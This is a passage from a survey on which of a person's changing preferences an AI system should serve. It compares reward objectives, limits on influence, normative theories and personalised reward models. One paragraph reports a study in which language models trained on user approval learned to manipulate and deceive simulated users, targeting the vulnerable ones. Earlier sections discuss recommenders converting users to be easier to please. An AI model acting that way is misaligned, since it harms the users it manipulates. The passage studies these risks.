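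This sum treats Bob's scores before and after conversion as if they were on the same scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't justify. If converted Bob's scores were 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, they would describe his preferences equally well. Showing him the content would then give a total of 10H − 110, which is always less than 10H. Whether the system converts Bob therefore depends on how the two sets of scores are scaled relative to each other, and his preferences before and after conversion don't determine that.

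A defender of real-time reward could say that if conversion were so bad, Bob would have scored it below −100. Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting scores in this way to strategic voting. Bob could lower his score until conversion no longer increased total reward, but converted Bob could then raise his scores until it did again, and this could continue forever.

Real-time reward can even favour a policy that the person would reject at every moment. In another of their examples, someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves her into a second cognitive state, in which she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A reader who treats the scores as amounts of happiness might accept this result. But if the scores only summarise her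 preferences, the larger numbers in the second state are no reason to move her there.

A developer could shorten the horizon, since a system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues study simple processes with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. They prove that if the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy brings about the change once the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon causes other problems. A system that plans one step ahead would favor a misleading headline, because it counts today's click but not the reader's trust that the site loses tomorrow. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait, but a longer horizon might let the system learn how to make its users addicted.

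### Serving the wishes a person starts with

Another option is to score every step by the person's initial reward function. The system then gains nothing from changing Bob's mind just to make him easier to please, and it leaves him alone if he starts out as his ordinary self.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy under that function is to show him conspiracy content forever. If his old views returned by chance, the system would convert him again despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the reward function regularly might not help, because each time the system asked, the converted Bob would say he wanted more conspiracy content.

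A robot can lock in a person's reward function without persuading her of anything, by keeping her from experiences that might change it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which the player comes to enjoy whatever task she does. At first she cares about delivering plates of soup and not about putting onions in the pot. A robot that serves her initial reward function has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when using one would improve her score, because she might start to enjoy adding them.

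Serving the initial reward function can also destroy the wish it is meant to fulfill. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to start. If he does, he will come to hate the life and score each further step of it at −10. The best policy by his initial reward function is to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is. One can easily construct versions in which he ends up arbitrarily badly off.

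The example doesn't prove that the later Derek is right. The earlier Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy, and he wanted it anyway. An assistant that leaves him alone spares the later Derek unhappiness but disappoints the earlier one. Few people would want an assistant to consider only one Derek's wishes.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the best policy under each objective in three cases: Bob starts out unconverted, Derek starts out ambitious, and a reader who still trusts a site can be given either clickbait or ordinary news. In the third case, giving the reader ordinary news counts as inaction.

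| Objective | What scores a step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reward function at that step | Convert | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Reward function at the end | Convert | Make him write, stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | Reward function at the start | Leave alone | Make him write | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Reward functions the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Make him write | Clickbait |
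| Constrained | Reward function at that step, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Present reward function, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Make him write | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One reward function chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every reachable reward function | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

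*Final reward* relies on hindsight, since people often judge events better after living through them. But it rewards a system for turning the person into someone who approves of what it did. Even over a single step, the system scores higher by converting Bob, because converted Bob scores that step at 100, while ordinary Bob scores being left alone at 10. With Derek, the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. This restores the ambitious Derek, who looks back on the poetry with approval.

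*Natural shifts* uses the reward functions that the person would have had if the system had done nothing, so it allows for personal growth and doesn't hold someone to the wishes of one particular day. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the assistant still makes him a miserable poet. Under this objective, a tutor or therapist also gets no credit for helping someone grow in ways she would not have managed alone.

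The *constrained* objective maximises real-time reward but allows only policies under which the person's reward function develops just as it would without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out nearly everything else, and in most of the examples only inaction is left. A tutor, for instance, can't teach much without affecting what a pupil finds interesting.

A *myopic* system plans only one step ahead, so it can't plan to change someone now for more reward later. It still serves clickbait, and if Bob is already converted, it keeps him that way. Myopia can also be hard to detect. For example, a video site might pick each video for its predicted effect on the length of the whole viewing session. The site makes one choice at a time, but if its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy of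 a system that plans ahead.

A *privileged* reward function is one that someone has decided in advance is correct, perhaps the one the person would have if she were fully informed and calm. A good choice leads to good behaviour, but the objective doesn't specify how to choose. Even if someone privileges Derek's ambition, the assistant still turns him into a person who no longer has it.

*Unambiguous improvement* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if

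expected return of the policy by R_θ ≥ expected return of inaction by R_θ, for every reachable θ.

From the accepted policies, the rule picks one that no other policy can beat on one reward function without scoring lower on another. This doesn't require deciding how much one self's reward is worth relative to another's. The rule sometimes lets a system act. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because he objects to the content now and would object to its absence once converted.

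A policy can pass the test of unanimous agreement and still be troubling. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The objective favours making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. Every version of him would rather drink two units than one, so the policy passes the test, although it leaves him more worried and still short of his target.

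Developers already choose among these objectives, usually without realising it. Carroll and colleagues match recommendation systems that learn from clicks with real-time reward, inverse reinforcement learning with initial reward, and learning from people's judgements of complete trajectories with final reward. These matches are loose, and the usual training of language models on human preferences resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, but myopic reward if each reply counts as a step.

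### How much does the comparison establish?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on a few examples with numbers they chose themselves, and they say that readers may disagree with their verdicts on the resulting policies. This doesn't prove that a satisfactory objective is impossible, and a ninth might do better. But they assumed that the system has full information about every reward function and how each action changes the person, which is far more than real systems have. So the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data about what people want at each moment.

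Their most general argument compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energised, she scores them at −100 and 100, and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's case has the same numbers and the same structure, yet many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the reward functions and transition probabilities must treat both alike, so these people would have to judge it wrong about one of them.

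One could reply that the numbers omit an important difference, since conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs while exercise doesn't mislead Diana. A richer model could include this, or it could let people score the ways they change, so that Diana could approve of becoming keen on exercise by exercising but not by being lied to. Carroll and colleagues agree that such *meta-preferences* would be useful, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice. Their argument shows that knowing a person's reward function at every moment isn't enough to decide which one counts, but it leaves open whether some further fact about the person would be enough in principle.

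Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems might reach acceptable compromises, because people manage, without any theory of which wishes count, to help friends whose wishes change. Unlike most friends, though, an AI system may have learned from millions of conversations which remarks make people easier to please.

### Limits on influence

Later work has tried to supply the missing information as limits on how a system may change someone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to Carroll and colleagues. They consider unambiguous improvement so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, and they argue that systems which structure people's choices can't avoid influencing them. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

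- Coherence: it should not set her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other.
- Endorsement: at the end, she should approve of what happened.
- Bounded influence: it should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- Accuracy: it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which her preferences depend.
- Open options: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

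These limits can separate cases that the reward functions alone could not. The limit on factual errors rules out converting Bob, if the theories are false, but allows the trainer to nudge Diana. It doesn't protect Derek, who becomes unhappy without believing anything untrue. The endorsement limit protects Derek, because he ends up hating the life of a poet, but on its own it would allow Bob's conversion, because he approves of it afterwards.

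The limit on influence compares the person's preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Σ d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]) ≤ B.

Here d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, and B is the total change allowed. A second limit applies to each step. The formula compares averages, so it can miss large changes. For example, a system that tossed a coin to decide whether to make someone a zealot for one party or for its rival could leave the average unchanged, and so would count as having no influence. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

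Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention protects existing harmful patterns, such as an addiction. They also accept that other sets of limits are possible and that the problem remains underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements. They present a mathematical sketch without experiments.

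The reason for a change may matter as much as its size. A participant whose rule became simpler during the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues might have worked out which characteristics mattered, which would be a reason to follow the later answers, or might have grown tired of weighing them all, which would be a reason to keep the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system should respond differently to different mechanisms of change. A similar difficulty arises for whole populations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system which ties its users closely to their past preferences will fit their society less and less well as conditions change.

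### Do deployed systems change what people want?

Bob is invented, but a simulation suggests that training can produce the behaviour his example illustrates. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else normally. The experiment shows that such training can reward manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how easily real people's wants would change.

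*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) provides the best evidence from a real platform. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. According to a summary by the University of St.Gallen, the effects on opinions about current policy issues were strong, but users' party identification didn't change.

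Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Users kept following the accounts they had started to follow while it was on. In the model, Bob returns to his ordinary self as soon as the system stops influencing him, but on X the algorithm's effects outlasted it, so it is doubtful that "doing nothing" would restore what someone would otherwise have wanted. The experiment also measured influence only relative to a chronological feed. A comparison with not using X at all could give a different answer, and it isn't obvious that either baseline represents the natural state of a person's opinions.

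This is strong evidence that a deployed system can shift opinions, but it doesn't show that the algorithm changed people because doing so made them easier to satisfy. People's policy opinions may also have shifted because they learned or were misled about the facts, without any change in what they ultimately want. Carroll and colleagues' θ covers both beliefs and preferences, so the experiment fits their model either way, but the accuracy limit would apply differently to the two cases.

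Changes in behaviour are even weaker evidence. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social cause made a platform's users more engaged, and they stayed more engaged after it ended. The evidence suggests that the recommendation system was a cause. It had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Someone who looked only at the users' activity might conclude that the campaign had given them new wants, when the system may have become better at finding things they already liked.

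## Is there a correct rule for selecting a person's reward function?

Even if the lunch app had a perfect record of what the woman in the canteen wanted in January and in March, it would still need a basis for choosing which wish to follow. More data about her would not provide one, but a standard of rationality or ethics might, if it singled out the right reward function for each person. An engineer would then only have to apply it. Such a standard would be a *normative solution* to the problem of selecting a reward function, and there is a serious argument that none exists.

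### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

- Rationality: standards of rationality restrict how a person's preferences fit together, but leave open what she prefers.
- Evidence: what a person does and says fits many reward functions, unless we assume something about which of her choices are mistakes.
- Ethics: no ethical standard singles out one of the reward functions that remain.

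If all three premises are true, whoever selects a reward function has to make a value judgement that no standard or data can settle. Without the premise about ethics, the argument would show only that rationality and data are not enough to select a reward function, and an ethical theory could still determine which one is right.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends the premise about rationality. Expected utility theory covers how a person should pursue her preferences and requires them to be consistent, but it doesn't cover where they should come from. She can't use it to work out how much animals' lives matter, or when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) makes the same point about machines. Reinforcement learning makes them rational only in the narrow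 sense of pursuing a given goal efficiently. An app that always orders cake and one that always orders salad can both be perfectly rational in this sense.

The premise about evidence rests on Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. The woman might take whatever is at the front of the counter because comparing every dish isn't worth the effort. A system that made this assumption would give more weight to choices she had thought about for longer, and little to the possibility that she was working against her own aims. This is a promising idea, but they recommend it partly for its "normative appeal", because it is a way of trying to make sense of people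 as rational. It is therefore a normative assumption, which the premise already requires.

An engineer could reply that nobody has to derive values from data. In an *assistance game*, for example, a system assumes that the person has a utility function and uses the data only to estimate it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) considers this reply and calls the assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise describes utility maximisation as value-laden, and reports that most of the alignment papers in its sample adopt it. *The Specification Trap* also calls the assumption false, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values conflict and have no common measure. That claim is more doubtful, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The premise about evidence requires only that somebody chose the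 assumption rather than deriving it from the data.

### Two senses of "non-normative"

If the argument is right, selecting a reward function is a non-normative problem, meaning that no norm dictates the answer. A system has to ask the person, because it can't derive her reward function from a theory. Much technical work assumes this. Regan and Boutilier observe that a system can often learn from data how the world responds to actions, because this stays fairly stable, while reward functions vary from user to user. Commuters who share a bus timetable, for example, differ in how much they value a saved minute. Shi and Knox define a "human-aligned" reward function as one that agrees with a given ordering of trajectories, and their method takes that ordering from the person.

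In another sense, the whole problem is normative, because every way of asking involves a judgement about what counts, such as whether to ask the woman while she is at the counter or the evening before. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that even choosing the questions requires a theory of value, since there are infinitely many possible comparisons and nobody can ask about more than a few.

The two claims are compatible because they answer different questions. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish *evaluative* terms, such as "good" and "better", from *deontic* ones, such as "right" and "ought". Goodness comes in degrees, while an action is either right or wrong. The app has to ask the woman how much better she considers cake than salad, which is an evaluative question. Its developers take a position on the deontic question of which of her evaluations the app ought to act on, whether or not they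 notice.

"Use whatever she says" is itself a norm, so it might count as a normative solution, and many people would accept it out of respect for her autonomy. But it leaves the selection to her, and it gives a definite result only if she would answer the same way whenever and however the app asked. If her answers conflict, the developers need a further rule for choosing among them.

### How much do the axioms settle?

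Formal results provide the best test of the premise about rationality. Bowling and colleagues proved that step-by-step rewards can represent a person's goals if and only if her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth axiom about adding the same step before two different futures. Her preferences then determine how much she discounts later rewards and everything about the reward function except its unit of measurement. Potential shaping no longer creates ambiguity, because her preferences cover every possible course of events, including those she can't bring about.

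This is a strong result, but the theorem takes her preferences as given. If we reversed all of them, so that she most wanted what she had least wanted, they would still satisfy all five axioms, and the theorem would give her the same reward function with its sign changed. The axioms therefore don't determine which of the two sets of preferences she ought to have.

Bowling and colleagues respond to the objection that people are irrational by arguing that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so someone may pursue a coherent goal incoherently. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that the person has a coherent goal.

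The axioms exclude some goals that look sensible. Suppose the commuter wants the cheapest way to work that gets her there on time on at least 90 per cent of mornings. The taxi is always on time and costs $15, and the bus is on time on 80 per cent of mornings and costs $3. She prefers the taxi, because the bus doesn't meet her condition. Then suppose a coin toss each morning decides between her choice and a taxi. If her choice is the bus, she will be on time on 90 per cent of mornings at an average cost of $9, so she now prefers the bus. This violates Independence, because mixing each option with the taxi has reversed her preference. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such conditions can break the axioms. We could call the commuter irrational or decide that Independence is too strict, and the theorem is compatible with either response.

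Completeness is also in dispute. The woman in the earlier example can't rank a job near her parents against a more interesting one far away, even when the near job comes with a better office. If she has the near job with the better office, she might swap it for the distant job, and then swap that for the near job with the ordinary office, which is worse than what she started with. Some philosophers conclude that rationality requires her to rank all the options. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, she can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to rank the two jobs.

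### How patient should a person be?

Most reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount factor. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether rationality requires one, and added three axioms about planning to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The most important is *dynamic consistency*, which requires a person's preferences today about what to do tomorrow to match her preferences when tomorrow comes.

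In Pitis's example, someone walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down to the next one but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Going from the high path to the low one as fast as possible is worth 70, and doing so after one more step on the high path is worth 60. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the extra step must have a reward of

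60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3.

Staying on the high path forever would then be worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, not 50. The same calculation gives −20 for the middle path, so the model ranks it above the high path, although the walker prefers the high path. This reversal occurs with every fixed discount factor but disappears if the discount can depend on the path. With a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5 for each step on the high path, the extra step gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying there gives 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as it should.

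The walker's preferences satisfy all seven axioms. The axioms require discounting in the long run but no particular rate, and they allow a discount factor above 1 for some steps. An engineer who gives the commuter a fixed discount factor is therefore making a choice the axioms don't require.

A person's goals can also differ in how much she discounts them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes someone who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, because the benefits of work come later. If we add the two goals together, four possible plans compare as follows:

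| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

She plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. The next day the figures are the same, so she plays again. If this continues, she ends up following the plan she values least.

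Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose that each goal and their combination satisfy the axioms, including dynamic consistency. Suppose also that every goal affects the combination, and that the combination ranks two options equally whenever all the goals do. If the goals may have different discount factors, no reward function that ignores the past can meet these conditions.

A reward function that depends on the past can meet them. After each day, we multiply the weight of each goal by its own discount factor, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she goes to work as planned.

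Here a standard of rationality does seem to correct a person's reward function. But Pitis points out that the theorem leaves the discount factor for the combined goals open, and calls this a normative question. Dynamic consistency also has a cost, because it lets her preferences on the first day decide everything that follows. Pitis suggests a compromise with a number η between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the weights from the past give way to her current ones. In one example, she gradually comes to value play only as an occasional treat:

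| η | Best plan | Value by her preferences on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

The value rises with η because the last column uses her first-day preferences. A later self could object to using them, and the axioms don't determine how long her first plan should bind her.

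### What would she want if she knew more?

Some philosophers accept that formal rationality can't supply the content of a person's reward function. They think the right reward function is the one she would have if she were well informed and had thought carefully.

This view is appealing because correcting a person's factual mistake doesn't impose anyone else's values on her. If the woman orders a salad without knowing that it contains nuts, to which she is allergic, the app would serve her badly by ordering it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a system might also account for her limited time to think, by inferring what she would come to want if she thought harder. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, from 2004. Roughly, a system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the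 people they wish they were. Yudkowsky proposed it for humanity as a whole, but one can also ask what a single person would want under those conditions.

But a person can become better informed in many ways. Suppose the woman reads a book about heart disease and then spends a month with friends who love baking. If she did these things in the opposite order, she might learn the same facts but end up with different views about cake. An engineer would have to decide which order to simulate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes in preferences have nothing to do with information. A person may practise an art to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. Her later preferences are neither better nor worse informed than her earlier ones, so we can't decide which to follow by asking what she would want with more information.

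Idealisation still corrects many errors. If every sensible way of informing the woman led her to choose salad, we would have a good reason to order salad. But somebody has to judge which ways are sensible, and the rule gives no answer when those ways lead her to different choices.

### What is good for her, whatever she wants?

Another answer is that a system could promote things that are good for a person regardless of her wishes, even improved ones, if there are any such things. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Someone who never had a chance to get an education may not want one, and a system that served her preferences would help to keep her uneducated.

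*AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) summarises a list of candidates that includes pleasure, happiness, the experience of beauty, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, and excellence in work and play. Pleasure alone doesn't seem to be enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that would give people any simulated experiences they liked, and many philosophers judge that a life spent in it would not be good.

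Even a correct list would not be a reward function, because it has no weights. The woman with the two job offers can have more time with her parents or more interesting work. A list that includes both relationships and achievement doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A theorist could add weights, but if they were the same for everyone, people with very different characters would all have to take the same job, given the same offers. If the weights depend on what each person cares about, somebody still has to ask her what she cares about. Even if a theory could identify the better life for her, it wouldn't follow that an app should push her towards it against her will.

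The list is more useful for excluding reward functions than for choosing among the rest. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a reward function that favours ignorance and loneliness is a bad one for a system to maximise on someone's behalf.

### The reward function in her brain

Butlin also considers whether a system could use the reward function that drives learning in the brain. In this account, the function describes what a person is innately disposed to treat as rewarding or punishing when she learns. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. She has to learn to value ice cream, books, sport and particular friends.

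One argument for using this function is that these innate values are her most fundamental ones, in the sense that she learned her other values from them and would have learned different ones in different circumstances. Also, if scientists could measure the function, engineers might not have to decide what mattered to her. A life that scored highly would probably include plenty to eat, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but Butlin cites theories that people also find progress in learning rewarding.

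Butlin gives three reasons for pessimism. First, the brain generates its own reward signals in response to what a person perceives, so electrical stimulation might produce a high-reward life without food or friends. Second, the relation between reward and pleasure is uncertain, and if they are the same, life in the experience machine would score very well. Third, people seem to learn what to value through several systems in the brain. A person doesn't have a single reward function if these systems use different ones, and may not have one at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people learn.

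Even if scientists found a single reward function, it wouldn't follow that a system should maximise it. The online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why, using the example of a robot that engineers reward for picking up trash. The reward reinforces whatever in the robot recognises trash, looks for it and puts it away, but it doesn't measure how good it is for the trash to be gone. Similarly, the rewards of company may have led the woman to love a particular friend. A system that maximised her innate reward might replace that friend with more stimulating people, even though it is the friend she now cares about.

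Butlin himself judges any such proposal by whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person. We need a view about what is good for people to make that judgment, so the brain's reward function can't replace such a view.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop looking for a person's overall reward function. They regard preferences as the product of reasons and values, such as health or honesty, and divide a decision into three stages. The woman judges each lunch by several standards, weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. A reward function represents only the result of the weighing, and using one assumes that the weighing always succeeds.

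They don't object to reward functions for limited tasks. People who are buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, so the commuter's exchange rate between minutes and dollars may be all that her travel app needs. The problem arises with an assistant that helps someone with everything, perhaps for years. Such an assistant might have a separate reward function for each task and maximise the total. If it gets 10 for planning a trip and 3 for completing a tax return, it has a reason to persuade the person to travel more. To avoid this, they suggest a system that ranks outcomes within each task but has no preference about which tasks it gets.

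Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching its user's preferences. It should be open about its uncertainty, and when the user can't rank two options, it should help her think without pretending to know which is better. It should respect the values behind her requests, which may sometimes matter more than the requests themselves, and it should refuse to harm others for her. They argue that developers already work towards such standards without describing it that way. People who compare a language model's answers for its developer usually judge which is more helpful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about a standard rather than about anyone's personal reward function.

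This is the most useful of the proposals for someone who has no settled reward function, because it tells a system how to behave when there is no definite one to find. But the lunch app still has to choose what to order in March. A good assistant would respect the woman's considered values, which might mean following her instruction from January, but it would also respect her freedom to change her mind, which might mean ordering the cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should avoid manipulation and let values change in acceptable ways, but Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives failed to settle which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant also has to learn each user's preferences. They don't offer a definitive list of norms and think that society should decide on one collectively.

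### Fair procedures

People who try to decide on such norms will disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel's view that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". An individual and a society may define this differently, and so may two members of the same society.

One response is to look for fair principles instead of true ones. It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different but reasonable views of life could live under common rules. They might find principles, such as basic human rights, that they all already accept for different reasons. They might ask which principles they would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows their own beliefs or position in society. Or they might debate the principles and vote on them.

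A procedure like this could set limits for the lunch app without settling what the woman really wants. Behind the veil, people wouldn't know whether they would turn out to be someone who gives in to temptation or someone who has sincerely changed her mind. They might agree that it is fair to both to let users bind themselves in advance, but only for a month at a time. The app would then order the cake in March because the January instruction would have expired, even if no one had shown that cake was better for her.

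Fairness is a normative standard too. Somebody has to decide who takes part, what they may know behind the veil of ignorance and how to count their votes, and different reasonable choices can produce different rules. But people who dislike the result of a fair procedure still have a reason to accept it.

### No agreed solution, or no solution?

The premise about rationality holds with a small correction, since axioms such as Independence exclude some goals that people might reasonably have. A proof supports the premise about evidence, but support for the premise about ethics is much weaker. Each proposed standard is incomplete or disputed, so there is no agreed solution, but a disputed standard may still be correct.

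Hume's principle that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" doesn't close this gap, although people often cite it as if it did. *The Specification Trap* notes that nobody has found a widely accepted way around the principle. But the principle allows for true normative premises. If it is true that an app should put a user's considered instructions above her later requests, then that premise and the facts about the woman imply that the app should order salad. Hume's principle shows that we need a normative premise, not that all such premises are arbitrary.

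Anyone who claims there is no solution must show either that no normative premise is true, or that all the true ones together still leave several reward functions to choose from. Philosophers remain divided about whether there are moral truths. It is easier to believe that, in particular cases, the true premises don't settle on one reward function. If time with one's parents and interesting work can't be measured on a common scale, then no single weighting of them is correct for the woman with two job offers, and she could take either job even under a complete moral theory. But this would have to be shown case by case, and it is much less plausible for the person with the nut allergy.

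Even if no single reward function is the right one, some would be clearly wrong. One example is the mirror image, in which the woman in the canteen wants to ruin her health. She would presumably reject it on reflection, acting on it would be bad for her, her brain treats illness as a punishment, and no good assistant would act on it. An engineer can therefore exclude it without deciding which of these standards is correct. But the standards give different answers about whether to follow her January wish or her March one, so the app's developers have to choose. They can at least tell her in January which wish the app will follow.

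## How well do methods built around one person work?

Developers already fit systems to individual people, though nobody has settled which reward function a system should use for each person. They usually judge such a system by its *accuracy*, which is how often it correctly predicts which of two options a person will choose. A lunch app can correctly predict nine times out of ten that the woman in the canteen will choose cake, whether she likes cake or keeps giving in to it, so high accuracy doesn't show that the app should order cake for her. But if a personal model predicts her choices no better than a model of people in general, there is little sign that it has learned anything about her in particular.

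### Shared features and personal weights

Developers of language models usually fit one reward function to the choices of everyone who compares answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, while one that mixes the answers in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. Fitting a separate reward function to each person would avoid this, but it could take thousands of choices per person.

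Barreto and colleagues therefore split the reward function into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person:

reward of an answer = w₁ · φ₁(answer) + w₂ · φ₂(answer) + …

Each φ is a shared feature, such as brevity or formality, and each w is a personal weight. The commuter's reward function has the same form, with minutes and dollars as its features. Here, though, a neural network learns the features from many people's choices, so nobody has to list them, provided the choices are grouped by person. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only her weights, using the usual loss for preference data. A handful of answers can be enough because there are few weights to fit.

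With so few answers, the fit can also go too far. Suppose the weight on brevity for people in general is 0.5, and a new user picks the longer of two answers three times out of three. The weight that makes her choices most probable is minus infinity, which implies that she will never pick a short answer. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the approach to generated images, limits this by writing

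personal weights = shared weights + individual deviation

and penalising large deviations. Say the penalty is half the squared deviation and the answers differ by one unit of brevity. Her three choices then move the weight from 0.5 to −0.58, and the predicted chance that she picks the longer answer rises from 38 to 64 per cent. After 20 such choices in a row it would be 88 per cent. Early predictions about a new user therefore depend heavily on other people's tastes, and someone with unusual tastes has to answer more questions before the system fits her.

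A person's weights may not mean much on their own, because many combinations of weights and features produce the same rewards (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*). Suppose someone's reward is 2 × brevity + 1 × formality. If the network had instead learned "brevity plus formality" as one feature and formality as the other, the same reward would be 2 × (brevity + formality) − 1 × formality. The weight on formality would now be negative, although the person likes formal answers as much as before. An app that presented these weights to people as their tastes could mislead them.

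### When a user's concern is not among the features

Suppose a user wants answers that cite their sources, but none of the model's features measures this. Two answers that differ only in their citations get the same reward whatever her weights are, so the model predicts an even split between them, and more choices from her will not change that. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) discusses the same failure in robot arms. If a person pushes the arm for a reason that matches none of the known features, a robot restricted to those features will misread the push. The paper proposes learning the reward function without a predefined list of features.

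Learning the features from data helps only if earlier users shared the new user's concern. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error across the population. When the number of people is large, the main term of the bound is

√( (2g / m) · (W/n + B) ),

where m is the number of people in the data and n is the number of choices from each. W measures how much the error varies between one person's choices, B measures how much the average error varies between people, and g depends on how certain we want to be. Collecting more choices from the same people shrinks only W/n. To shrink the part that comes from B, one has to recruit more people. If W and B are equal, 10,000 choices from 10,000 people give a bound about seven times smaller than 10,000 choices from 100 people.

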